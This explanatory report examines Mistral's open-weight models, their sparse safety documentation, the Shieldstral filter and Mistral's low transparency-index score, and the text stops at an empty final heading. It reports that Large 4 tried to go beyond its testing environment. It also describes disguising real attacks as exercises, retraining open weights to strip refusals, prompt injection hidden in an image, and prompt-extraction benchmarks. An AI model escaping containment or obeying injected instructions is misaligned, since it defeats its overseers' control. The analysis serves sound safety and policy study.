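# Safety documentation of Mistral's open-weight models and Mistral's obligations under the EU AI Act

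## What does Mistral release, and which documents could show whether a model is safe?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, AI systems that answer questions, write software and increasingly operate other programs on a user's behalf. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*, three French researchers founded it in April 2023: Arthur Mensch, now chief executive, who came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta's AI research organisation. The company is based in Paris and sells mainly to businesses and governments. According to Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, it offers models, developer tools, applications and computing capacity to sectors including finance, manufacturing, defence and energy. In September 2026 it raised three billion euros at a valuation of more than 21 billion, in a round that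 Samsung Electronics led, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which relies on the company's announcement.

### Open weights and closed models

A trained language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is useful. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, but may withhold anything else.

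An open-weight release may leave out a good deal of information about the model. The European Open Source AI Index is a public database on the openness of AI models. Its entry *Mistral Large 3* lists the model's weights as available on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share models. It also records that Mistral provided no information about the data used in either stage of training.

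Mistral keeps other models closed. Customers use these through an API, a connection that sends their text to Mistral's servers and returns an answer. Medium 3, released in May 2025, was a closed model, though Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, pointed to a hint of another open release at the end of its announcement. rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds* lists Codestral, which writes code, and Moderation, which flags harmful text, among the closed models in the current range.

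Whether Mistral releases a model's weights determines who can act on its safety afterwards. While a model runs only on Mistral's servers, Mistral can monitor traffic, block requests or replace the model. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that Mistral planned to monitor access and automatically block malicious requests for the October 2026 preview of Large 4, its biggest model. Mistral can't do any of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, presented this to the same outlet as an advantage, since nobody can easily cut off a model whose weights are all over the internet. But a model that turns out to be dangerous is just as hard to cut off. Anyone with a copy can also train it further, which can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Evidence about the safety of an open-weight model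 therefore has to come with the release, or from outsiders who download and test it.

### The main releases

Mistral has released dozens of models, many of them for narrow jobs such as transcription or reading scanned pages. The table lists the main general-purpose models and the two Pixtral models, built to read images as well as text. Most of the dates come from Mistral's *Changelog*, and the date of Mistral 7B comes from Mistral's list of its blog posts. Mistral's *Model weights* gives the older licences, the Large 2 page by Mistral (2024) gives that model's size, and heise's *Mistral 3* gives the sizes of the Mistral 3 family.

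| Model | Release | Parameters | Licence | Weights public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 123 billion | Mistral Research License | Yes |
| Pixtral 12B | 17 September 2024 | 12 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 18 November 2024 | 124 billion | Mistral Research License | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | Undisclosed | Proprietary | No |
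| Mistral 3 family: Large 3 and three Ministral 3 models | 2 December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion active); 14, 8 and 3 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Mistral Small 4 | 16 March 2026 | 119 billion (6 billion active) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | No figure in the changelog | Modified MIT | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | Preview 6 October 2026; weights 29 October 2026 | About 1 trillion (49 billion active) | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Yes |

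Some rows give a second, smaller number because those models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). The second number counts the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. Active parameters largely determine how fast the model runs and how much it costs to run, while total parameters determine how much memory it needs.

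"Open" also covers different permissions. Apache 2.0 allows practically any use, including commercial use. The Mistral Research License allows only research and other non-commercial use, as Willison pointed out in *Mistral Large 2* when that model appeared. A company that wanted to earn money with Large 2 had to use Mistral's paid API or buy a commercial licence from Mistral. Mistral's licensing of its biggest models has varied. It restricted Large 2 and Pixtral Large, released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, and a year later wrote a separate licence for Large 4.

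### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened the public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, through its API only, and promised the weights by the end of the month. Journal du Net gave 27 October as the planned date, but the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026). *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (Euronews, 2026) reported the release the same day. Sources give the model's active parameters as either 49 or 52 billion. Both figures are correct, because the higher one includes the layers that turn text into numbers and back (Cornelißen, 2026). Large 4 is now the company's flagship, and Mistral's page for Large 3 (Mistral, 2025) marks that model as deprecated from 31 October and points users to Large 4.

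The model Mistral published on 29 October differs from the one in the preview. In the three weeks between them, Mistral continued reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful answers. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work in a command-line terminal, rose from 28% to 41%, as Stanciuc reports. Any safety evidence from early October, including whatever Mistral's partners found during the preview, therefore concerns an earlier and weaker model. Those findings may well apply to the published weights, but somebody would have to check.

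Mistral adapted the licence from the permissive MIT licence. According to Cornelißen, anyone may use the model, change it, train it further and pass it on, for profit or otherwise, but a firm that runs a "model as a service" business, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. The licence defines such a service as one in which outside customers reach the model through an API or a hosted endpoint and have substantial control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company needs no extra permission to use Large 4 internally or to build it into fixed functions of its own software. Cornelißen finds the boundary vague for products whose customers can type more or less what they like. According to news.at, this is not a classic open-source licence like Apache 2.0, a difference that can matter for a provider's legal duties.

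Few individuals will run Large 4 at home, because Mistral's examples spread it over eight data-centre processors and even the compressed version needs four. This hardware requirement limits casual misuse, though anyone with enough money can rent such machines. It also means many of the people who rely on the release documents work at downstream providers, companies that build an AI system on someone else's model.

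### Which documents bear on safety

Nearly every open model has a model card, a short text that the developer publishes with the model to describe its use, performance and limits. Engineers read it to decide whether the model suits their task and to learn how to run it. Mistral's card for Large 3, a typical example, covers the model's architecture, its languages, its ability to read images and call other software, the amount of text it can take in at once, its licence and suggested uses. A model card can include a section on hazards, but the format does not require one.

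A system card is a longer release document that reports safety tests and mitigations, the measures a developer takes to reduce a risk. A good one identifies the version tested, describes what the testers tried, gives the results, including bad ones, and explains what the developer changed in response. Its readers include researchers, journalists, regulators, and the people at downstream providers who are responsible for what their product does. Some developers use the title "model card" for documents with all the contents of a system card, so the title doesn't reliably show which kind a document is.

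A safety framework comes earlier and covers more than one model. In it, the developer states in advance which abilities it would consider dangerous and at what level, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. Regulators and outside critics can then check a release against these commitments. Without a framework, a developer that gets a worrying result can decide afterwards that the result was acceptable.

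Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful output. A red-team report describes the testers, their access to the model, their methods and how long they worked. It often gives an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that produced a harmful answer. The full report is mainly for the developer's own safety staff and sometimes for a government body, since it may contain working instructions for misuse. The public usually gets at most a summary in the system card. An announcement that red-teaming is under way is much weaker evidence than a report. In its preview post, Mistral announced that security companies, vetted partners and state authorities were red-teaming Large 4 with reduced moderation. This establishes that capable people were testing the model, but not what they found.

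Providers of general-purpose AI models, which perform many distinct tasks and can be built into many systems by others, have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025. In 2025, Mistral signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code on how to meet those duties. A regulator may therefore hold documents that the public never sees, and customers may hold others. In its launch post for Small 4, Mistral (2026) directs customers to technical documentation on its AI Governance Hub, where it also offers a documentation file for Large 3. If a public model card reports no hazard tests, Mistral may still have run some, but the card gives the public no results to check.

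### What a reported hazard test looks like

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, published in August 2025, is a useful example. Despite its title, it has the contents of a system card. The two gpt-oss models have open weights, so OpenAI faced the same problem as Mistral, that anyone could retrain the models for harm after release. Before release, OpenAI's researchers retrained a copy of the larger model for harm themselves.

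OpenAI first trained the copy to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology tasks with access to a web browser and, separately, on hacking exercises. It tested the altered models for dangerous knowledge and skill and compared the results with the "High" level already defined in its safety framework. In biology and chemistry, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. An internal advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI also ran the biology tests on other developers' open models to see whether its release would add to what was already available. On most of the tests, at least one of those models came close to the altered gpt-oss.

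Readers can dispute this evidence because OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the outcome, and because success on written biology questions is only a proxy for what a person could do in a laboratory. But the document is specific enough to dispute, since it identifies a feared harm, describes a version of the model that the testers had made as dangerous as they could, and reports a measurement, a threshold and a decision.

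Release documents often contain figures that look like hazard test results but measure something else. Large 4 scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, in which, as Stanciuc explains, a model has to find, reproduce and repair real memory-handling flaws in open-source programs. Mistral presents this as a strength for defenders, which it is, but attackers also need to find and reproduce flaws. To turn such a score into a hazard test, a developer would have to state what score would worry it and what a malicious user could achieve. Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but that rate measures the model as released, whereas OpenAI began its test by training the model not to refuse.

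## What do the documents released with Mistral's models say about safety?

When Mistral releases a model, it normally publishes a launch post on its blog and a model card on Hugging Face, and sometimes a technical paper as well. The model cards for Large 3 and Small 4 describe performance and setup but contain almost nothing about harm. Mistral wrote more about safety when it released Large 4, but almost all of it is about hacking.

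### Large 3 and Small 4

Mistral's launch post for Small 4, published in March 2026, covers the model's architecture, speed, recommended hardware and intended users, but does not discuss safety. It compares Small 4 on three benchmarks with rivals that include gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two OpenAI models whose hazard tests OpenAI published. The post reports that Small 4 scores higher than gpt-oss-120b on a programming test while writing 20% less, but it has no information about how either model responds to requests for help with a weapon.

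The card is longer, mainly because it contains a lot of sample code. The closest it comes to a safety statement is at the very end, under the licence, where Mistral forbids any use that violates "any third party's rights, including intellectual property rights". This condition restricts the user but doesn't describe what the model will or won't do.

One code sample on the Small 4 card needs a warning but doesn't have one. The sample gives the model a calculator and asks it to solve equations shown in an image from a website. It then passes whatever expression the model writes to `eval`, a Python function that executes code. The model could write an expression that deletes files, for instance because an attacker has hidden instructions in the image. People do copy demonstrations like this into products, although experienced engineers know not to use `eval` this way. The Large 3 card contains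 the same calculator function.

NVIDIA, which offers Large 3 on its own service, republishes that model's card with some additions. Mistral's part of the card lists three known limitations, none of which is about harm. Dedicated reasoning models can beat Large 3 at strict reasoning, models built for vision can beat it on images, and its size makes it hard to deploy.

Mistral's advice to deployers is similar. It recommends describing the intended use clearly in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation), setting a low temperature, which makes the answers less random, and providing as few tools as the job requires. Mistral's stated reason for limiting tools is that too many overload the model, though having fewer would also limit the damage a misbehaving model could do.

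The card's benchmark table contains a better candidate for a known limitation, which the list of limitations omits. The base version of Large 3, before its training as an assistant, correctly answered 23.79% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each. Mistral presents this score as a comparison with other models, in which Large 3 beats DeepSeek 3.1 and trails Kimi K2, both Chinese open models. The finished assistant may do better, especially with a search tool, but a law firm or a hospital would surely want to know that the underlying model gets most such questions wrong or doesn't answer them.

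NVIDIA's page advises developers to test the model for their own use before deployment and to address unforeseen misuse. NVIDIA wrote those passages, so they aren't evidence of anything Mistral tested or considered.

The table compares these documents with the post in which Mistral announced the Large 4 weights. The Large 3 column leaves out NVIDIA's additions.

| | Large 3: card, in NVIDIA's version | Small 4: post and card | Large 4: post of 29 October 2026 |
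| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks considered | None | None | Help with real cyberattacks |
| Safety training | No description | No description | Mentions built-in guardrails, without the method |
| Hazard test results | None | None | Refusal rate for malicious cyber requests |
| Outside testers | Human raters, for answer quality | None | Security vendors, for finding and repairing flaws; human raters, for code |
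| Known limits | Reasoning, vision, difficulty of deployment | None | No list |
| Advice to deployers | System prompt, temperature, tools, image shape | Temperature, reasoning setting, software | Reasoning modes, customisation |
| Capability benchmarks | Five, plus human preference ratings | Three, against other developers' models | Six in the text, plus human preference ratings |

The documents for the three releases report a total of fourteen benchmark results for capability and one for whether a model refuses harmful requests. This count is crude, since one careful hazard test would be worth more than a dozen refusal scores, but it does show which results Mistral expected its readers to want.

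Mistral's list of blog posts sums up Mistral 7B, the company's first model, only by its claimed performance and licence: "The best 7B model to date, Apache 2.0". The list now describes both Pixtral models as deprecated and directs readers to documentation for newer models, although downloaded copies of Pixtral still work.

ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, has captured eight versions of Mistral's documentation page for Medium 3.5. Its summary of the page covers the licence, prices, the amount of text the model accepts and the functions customers can call. The changes it recorded in August 2026 included new prices and a link to Shieldstral, a safety filter Mistral had just released. Mistral edits such pages after release, so a company that relies on one should keep a dated copy.

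### Large 4 and its cyber capabilities

Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the text of Mistral's post announcing the Large 4 weights. Six sentences deal with misuse, all in the section on cybersecurity. The post does not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, fraud, or child sexual exploitation. Mistral released the weights before the full technical report, which it promised "soon" and in which one would expect to find results on misuse.

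The only misuse measurement is a 96.6% refusal rate on malicious cyber requests, which Mistral describes as the highest it has measured among open models. If that figure is accurate, the model would still answer about 34 of every thousand such requests. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the figure as an average over three public test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. All three cover many kinds of harm besides hacking, so either Mistral used only the hacking questions, or the figure covers harmful requests in general and "malicious cyber requests" is imprecise. The post doesn't make clear which is true, or explain how hard the testers tried to disguise their requests, which can change a refusal rate a great deal.

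Disguise is an important question because of the capabilities Mistral claims for Large 4. When Mistral opened the preview, it reported that Large 4 had solved 93% of Cybench and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had scored near zero because they refused parts of the work, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* explains that Cybench consists of 40 challenges from security competitions. In a typical challenge of this kind, the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieves a hidden piece of text. The techniques are the same as in a real attack, which differs only in its target and lack of permission.

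Large 4 refuses nearly all the requests that Mistral's testers counted as malicious and carries out nearly all the break-ins that it takes to be exercises. Mistral presents this as the right behaviour, and for honest users it is. But the model has to judge whether a break-in is authorised from what the user tells it, so someone attacking a company could describe the target as a competition exercise. A useful misuse test would rewrite real attacks in that form and count how many the model completes, but Mistral reports no such test in the post.

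After the preview opened, Mistral monitored how customers used the model for security work. It saw the model refuse "black-box" attacks on live targets, meaning attacks on running systems whose code the attacker can't see. But Mistral also wrote that "we see a potential for uplift to conduct real attacks", where uplift means the extra ability a person gains from using the model. It didn't say how large the uplift would be, who would gain from it or which tasks it would involve. For example, an attacker could plausibly ask the model to find and reproduce a flaw in open-source software, where the code is available and the request looks defensive, and then use the result against a live system by hand.

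This admission is the most informative safety statement in any of the three releases, and Mistral deserves some credit for publishing it. It's also odd that it appears in the announcement of the weights. Mistral responded by modifying its guardrails and promising further updates over the coming months, but those changes don't affect downloaded copies. The customers it had monitored were also using the weaker preview version, so the published weights may provide more uplift.

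Mistral is more cautious with a variant of the same model specialised in penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission. It gives early access to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense. Partners go through vetting, agree to contractual safeguards and may test only systems that they own or have explicit authority to attack. Mistral evidently thinks that this level of skill needs access control. Yet anyone can train the public weights further, and in the same post Mistral advertises a service for adapting Large 4 to customers' own security data. The restriction achieves a lot if the specialised variant is much more capable than anything an outsider could easily make, but without results for both versions, nobody outside Mistral can tell whether it is.

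Outside testing is similarly hard to interpret. Mistral reduced the model's moderation for red-teaming before release, which was appropriate because users can remove the model's refusals. news.at, citing Mistral, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing open and closed models to understand what they can do. But in its 29 October post, Mistral describes its work with security vendors as a test of the model's strengths in reproducing and repairing flaws. It doesn't report what anyone found when they tried to misuse the model, or whether any finding could have delayed the release.

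Pierre Stock of Mistral also told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said this was expected and that Mistral had been able to prevent it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions*. Mistral's post announcing the weights doesn't mention this. A system card would normally describe what the model attempted, how often, and what stopped it. Downstream providers especially need those details because, if they let Large 4 run programs on their own machines, they have to contain the model themselves, as Mistral did in its tests.

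The post also reports that Large 4 resisted 97.1% of the attacks in the B3 Agent Security Benchmark, up from 93.3% for the preview. These attacks try to make a model reveal its system prompt or act on malicious code that someone has slipped into its input. The benchmark therefore measures how well the model protects the company that deploys it against outsiders. It doesn't test whether the model resists misuse by the person running it.

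### The safety prompt, the filters and the child-safety commitments

Mistral also offers optional tools to limit misuse. The simplest is a safety prompt, a few lines that an operator can add to the system prompt. It begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and instructs the model to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. It needs no extra software and adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

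The Moderation API, launched in November 2024, is a separate service that flags text customers send it in set categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. According to ConductAtlas, the documentation page for Medium 3.5 lists it among the available functions, with one version for conversations. Because the filter is closed, a bank that runs Mistral's open weights in its own data centre to keep customer messages private would have to send those messages to Mistral to have them checked.

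Shieldstral, released in August 2026, avoids that problem. The small open-weight model checks text and images and fits on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that most such filters are trained on a fixed list of harm categories, so a customer who wants different rules has to retrain the filter. With Shieldstral, the customer writes the rule as a yes-or-no question.

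Each request has three parts. The first sets the context and how strict the filter should be, and can include a definition of unsafe content. The second is the question, for instance "Does this content promote physical violence?" The third is the material to judge, which can be a user's message, a model's answer, both together, or an image. Shieldstral then computes one raw score for "yes", *y*, and one for "no", *n*, and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

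score = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*)

If *y* is 2 and *n* is 0, the score is about 0.88. The customer chooses the score above which messages are blocked. A children's app might use a threshold of 0.3, which would also block some harmless messages, while a tool for security researchers might use 0.95.

The main difficulty was getting the filter to follow rules it had never seen, because a filter trained on a fixed set of rules tends to memorise them. To prevent this, Mistral wrote groups of easily confused rules and had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a similar one. For example, a message might threaten someone without describing any violence. Shieldstral has to use the wording of the rules to tell such cases apart. Mistral also converted public safety datasets with conflicting labels into the three-part format, and finally merged several trained versions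 of the model into one.

Mistral claims that Shieldstral matches or outperforms open filters up to seven times its size and sets a new record for moderating images and text together. The text of the post contains no individual scores but refers readers to a technical report. Mistral tested the filter on material held back from training, which is the minimum needed to support such a claim. Mistral also lists what still needs work, including coverage of more languages and reliability on longer documents.

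The filter accepts at most 32,000 tokens, according to Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), compared with 256,000 for Small 4 and up to a million for Large 4. A deployer would have to check longer conversations in pieces, and could miss a harmful request that a user spread across several of them.

Mistral documented its safety filter, Shieldstral, more fully at launch than its flagship model. The filter came with a technical report, an account of its training and a list of open problems. Its model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, links to both the post and the report.

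But even a good filter doesn't replace documentation of the model it guards. If Shieldstral caught 95% of dangerous chemistry answers, a deployer would still need to know whether the model can give correct instructions for a nerve agent or only a garbled version of a textbook, because the remaining 5% matter far more in the first case. The deployer also has to write the filter's questions, and without hazard results may never think to ask about the one subject on which the model is dangerous. Some failures also involve no forbidden content, such as a model leaving its test environment by running ordinary commands.

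The filter also does not bind anyone who downloads the weights, because Shieldstral is a second program that an operator runs alongside the main model and can switch off. This works for a company that wants to keep its own users in check, but it does not stop an operator who wants the harmful output.

Mistral has also made child-safety commitments with Thorn, a US non-profit that works against the sexual exploitation of children. Such commitments concern how a company builds and releases its models. Finding out whether a particular model will produce sexual material about children requires testing that model.

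### Mistral's case for leaving safeguards to deployers

Mistral's first reason for making so much of this optional is that harm depends on context. In the Shieldstral post, Mistral argues that the same content can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity research and harmful on a mental-health platform, so no single list of forbidden categories can be correct. A company that knows its users can set the rules better than the model's developer can.

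The second reason Mistral gave, in the preview post quoted by ITPro, is that closed models' safety filters can block defenders from proving that a flaw is real, which is often the first step in defending software. Attackers, meanwhile, get around those filters with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. On this view, strict filters mostly hold back people who follow the rules. Open weights let an organisation apply its own security policy instead of its supplier's.

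The third reason is independence, since Stock points out that nobody can easily cut users off from public weights. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* also quotes him as saying "it's impossible to contain access", which includes access by attackers.

The defenders' argument has evidence behind it. If closed models score near zero on security exercises because they refuse, a hospital's security team can't rely on them for that work. But a developer can serve such teams without releasing the weights to everyone, by vetting them and giving them a less restricted model, as Mistral itself does with the specialised Large 4. This is slower and leaves out small organisations that nobody has vetted, so open weights keep some advantage. How much open weights help defenders overall depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from the same model, and Mistral's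 documents contain no estimate of that.

The point about jailbreaks is weaker than it looks, because when attackers break through a closed model's filters, the developer can notice, close the account and repair the filter. Mistral noticed the potential for uplift in Large 4 by watching traffic on its own service.

Context matters less for the worst harms. Sexual images of children and working instructions for making a nerve agent are unacceptable whoever the customer is. Mistral could let deployers set the rules on insults, medical advice or penetration testing and still test every model for a short list of the worst harms and publish the results.

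If deployers are responsible for safeguards, they need more information about the model, because they have to decide what to guard against. Mistral's argument explains why it might refuse to set one policy for everyone, but not why it would leave out the facts a deployer needs to set its own. Mistral may give some of those facts to customers through its AI Governance Hub, but a developer who downloads the weights from Hugging Face starts with the model card.

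Mistral is also inconsistent about how much safety work it leaves to those who host its models. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, it warns that its API protections don't carry over when customers host Large 4 themselves, and that they have to add their own. Yet its launch post cites the B3 result as proof that "anyone hosting the model can run a safe agent without additional tuning". The two statements can be reconciled if "safe" means resistant to the attacks in that benchmark, but an engineer who reads only the launch post will probably take it to mean more.

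## How does Mistral's disclosure compare with other developers'?

Most AI companies leave a good deal out of their release documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares thirteen developers by checking whether each disclosed the same set of facts. Mistral came eleventh, with 18 points out of 100. The average was about 41, and IBM came first with 95.

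### How the Stanford index works

A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many purposes, roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the index since 2023. They use 100 indicators, each to check whether a developer has made a particular fact public. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards.

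An adequate answer earns one point, with no partial credit. For example, Mistral states in its terms that it trains on data from the free, Pro and Student versions of Le Chat, its chatbot, unless the user opts out. The relevant indicator requires the five largest sources of such data, and Mistral got no point because its terms don't directly identify them.

On many indicators, a developer can also earn the point by admitting that it doesn't do something. For example, a company that says nobody outside the company tested its model before release gets the same point as one that names its outside testers.

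The team asked 23 developers to write their own reports, and seven did. Mistral wasn't one of the seven, so the team compiled Mistral's report from public sources, including company websites, code repositories, model cards and papers. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 ran the same search separately. For Mistral, the agent found material that the researchers had missed on 12 of the indicators about use. The researchers then checked its findings, since it also returned irrelevant material.

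Two team members scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores across all companies and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sent each company its draft scores and invited corrections. These corrections raised the average score by almost ten points, so a company that takes part can score considerably higher than one that doesn't.

### Mistral's 18 points

Mistral's indicator scores in the *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, add up to 18 out of 100. Mistral earned none of the 34 points for resources, 6 of the 30 for the model and 12 of the 36 for use. Only Midjourney and xAI scored lower, with 14 each.

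Mistral scored 55 in the previous edition, in May 2024, according to Stanford University (2025). But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. The 2024 edition also relied on the companies' own reports, which could include information they hadn't disclosed before.

These changes probably don't explain the whole fall. Anthropic also wrote its own report in 2024 and left it to the team in 2025, but it lost five points, while Mistral lost 37. Mistral's fall is the largest among the six companies whose changes Wan and colleagues list, ahead of Meta's 29 points.

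Mistral did best on the safeguards it offers companies that build on its models. It earned four of the five points, slightly above the average, for features such as an optional safety prompt and for guidance on responsible use. This fits its view that deployers should set their own safeguards, but Mistral did much worse on the risk information they would need to do so.

### Risks and training data

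The table compares the indicator for capability tests with the ten indicators most directly related to risk. The last column shows how many developers met each one. The count for indicator 50 is inferred from the counts for the other risk indicators and each company's score for the group.

| Indicator | What the developer has to disclose | Mistral's score | Developers that met it, out of 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
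| 44 | Results of capability tests, at release | 1 | 12 |
| 47 | The risks it considered during development | 0 | 9 |
| 48 | Results of risk tests, at release | 0 | 4 |
| 49 | Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | Outside organisations that tested the model before release | 0 | 2 |
| 51 | Parties it contracted to test for risks | 0 | 5 |
| 52 | Safety measures it added in the later stages of training | 0 | 8 |
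| 53 | Which risk each measure addresses | 0 | 5 |
| 54 | How well the measures work | 0 | 3 |
| 55 | Code and prompts for repeating the tests of those measures | 0 | 0 |
| 58 | The level of risk at which it would delay or block a release | 0 | 7 |

Most developers publish more about capabilities than about risks. Wan and colleagues suggest one reason is that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the company. Mistral's launch post for Medium 3, the model they assessed, contained fourteen capability scores and a set of human evaluations comparing it with competitors' models, but they found no risk results.

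But Mistral also scored zero on disclosures that most developers made. Nine of the thirteen disclosed which risks they had considered, and seven disclosed thresholds. A developer can disclose both without revealing how it built the model or publishing test results.

Mistral came close on two of these indicators. Its Moderation API sorts harmful text into nine categories, which suggests what risks concern the company, but Stanford CRFM wanted a list of the risks Mistral had considered while developing Medium 3. Mistral has also committed to stress-testing its models throughout development for their ability to produce child sexual exploitation material, and to using the findings in training. It got no point for this because it didn't describe a specific mitigation.

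Mistral could have earned the point on seven of the ten risk indicators (50 to 55 and 58) by stating that it had no outside testers, safety measures or thresholds, depending on the indicator. A zero on any of these seven therefore shows that Mistral did not address the question, but it may still have done the work.

Mistral also scored zero on all twenty indicators about training data, which cover the data's sources, processing, size and content. It had openly stated on its help site, "We do not communicate on our training datasets," and explained that it keeps the datasets and the training logic proprietary.

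Many of Mistral's competitors disclose nearly as little about their data. Eight of the thirteen developers scored zero on the five indicators for data size, content and availability, and Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as a reason developers withhold this information. But IBM earned full marks on these indicators with Granite 3.3, an open-weight model, so a company can sell models and still describe their data.

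This secrecy also makes Mistral's capability scores harder to interpret. If the training data included benchmark questions, the model may have memorised the answers, and outsiders can't easily check without knowing what the training data contained. No developer in the index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and benchmark questions.

### Points for forbidding tests

The scorers awarded three of Mistral's 18 points (points 77, 78 and 79) for a single clause that makes outside safety research harder. In the terms of service that Stanford CRFM quoted in 2025, Mistral forbids users to bypass its products' security or moderation mechanisms, or to perform "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing".

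Indicator 77 covers bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Indicator 78 covers how outsiders can report flaws responsibly, and indicator 79 covers safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against researchers who test a model in good faith. A company earns the point for an indicator even if its answer is a clear "no", and the scorers reasoned that a company that forbids testing has made clear that it offers none of these.

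The inference is reasonable for the bug bounty and the safe harbour, but weaker for the reporting process, since a company could forbid testing and still have a procedure for someone who finds a flaw by accident.

These points also distort one comparison between companies. Mistral scored 43% on monitoring after release, the same as Google and more than Meta's 29%, but all of its score comes from the ban on testing. A reader who sees only the percentage would probably assume that Mistral has some arrangement for outside researchers.

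The ban mattered a lot for Medium 3 because its weights were closed. Independent researchers normally had to reach the model through a hosted service, and testing its defences on Mistral's own platform could breach the terms. Researchers can download Large 3 and attack their own copy, because its Apache 2.0 licence has no such restriction. But those results wouldn't cover the filters Mistral runs on its own service.

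At least one other point looks too generous. Indicator 91 covers how people can detect text the model generated. Stanford CRFM awarded the point because Mistral's terms mention watermarking, but the clause describes watermarking the models Mistral supplies to certain customers so that it can trace those models. That would help Mistral find out who leaked a model, but it wouldn't necessarily help anyone recognise the model's writing. Without this point and the three for the testing ban, Mistral would have scored 14, level with Midjourney and xAI.

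### Does the score apply to the open models?

The main limit of the Stanford result is that it concerns Medium 3, a closed model released in May 2025. The team compiled its reports in May and June 2025 and scored them over the following months. It credited Mistral with signing the Code of Practice, but the score can't reflect Mistral's later disclosures or its releases of Large 3, Small 4 and Large 4.

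Large 3 would probably have scored higher, because Mistral published its weights and size, and anyone with the files can study its architecture. This could add about three points. The risk scores would probably have stayed at zero, because the model card has no hazard tests or list of risks.

A developer that publishes its models' weights may disclose little else. Among open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points in the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

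The European Open Source AI Index covers Large 3, but it assesses openness and has no category for safety. In the version of 9 April 2026, the entry for Large 3 lists no training code, paper or information on the training data.

The index entry describes the model card as containing "primarily inference information", meaning instructions for running the model. This is broadly right, although Mistral's card also has benchmark results. But the link beside the description leads to the card for MiniMax-M2.5, another company's model.

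The European Open Source AI Index had more errors in an earlier version, dated 26 December 2025. That version gave Large 3's release date as February 2025, but Mistral's changelog lists 2 December 2025. It also cited the model card, licence and paper for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from 2023, as sources for several statements about Large 3, including that Mistral had trained the assistant version on publicly available conversations. The April version corrected the date and replaced the statement about training with a note that Mistral had provided no information.

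The central finding holds despite these mistakes. Mistral says it doesn't discuss its datasets, which agrees with the entry on training data, and the weights are public. Mistral's pages are a safer source for anything more detailed.

Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European index on the day Mistral released Large 3, accused the company of "open-washing", by which he meant passing off open weights as open source. He noted that Mistral had recently signed a letter supporting open data. He named Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, as an example of genuine openness.

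Anyone can give a downloaded model dangerous requests and record its answers, so Liesenfeld went too far in arguing that true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible without documented data. He is right, though, that some questions depend on the data, such as whether a benchmark score reflects skill or memorization.

### The 2026 safety rating

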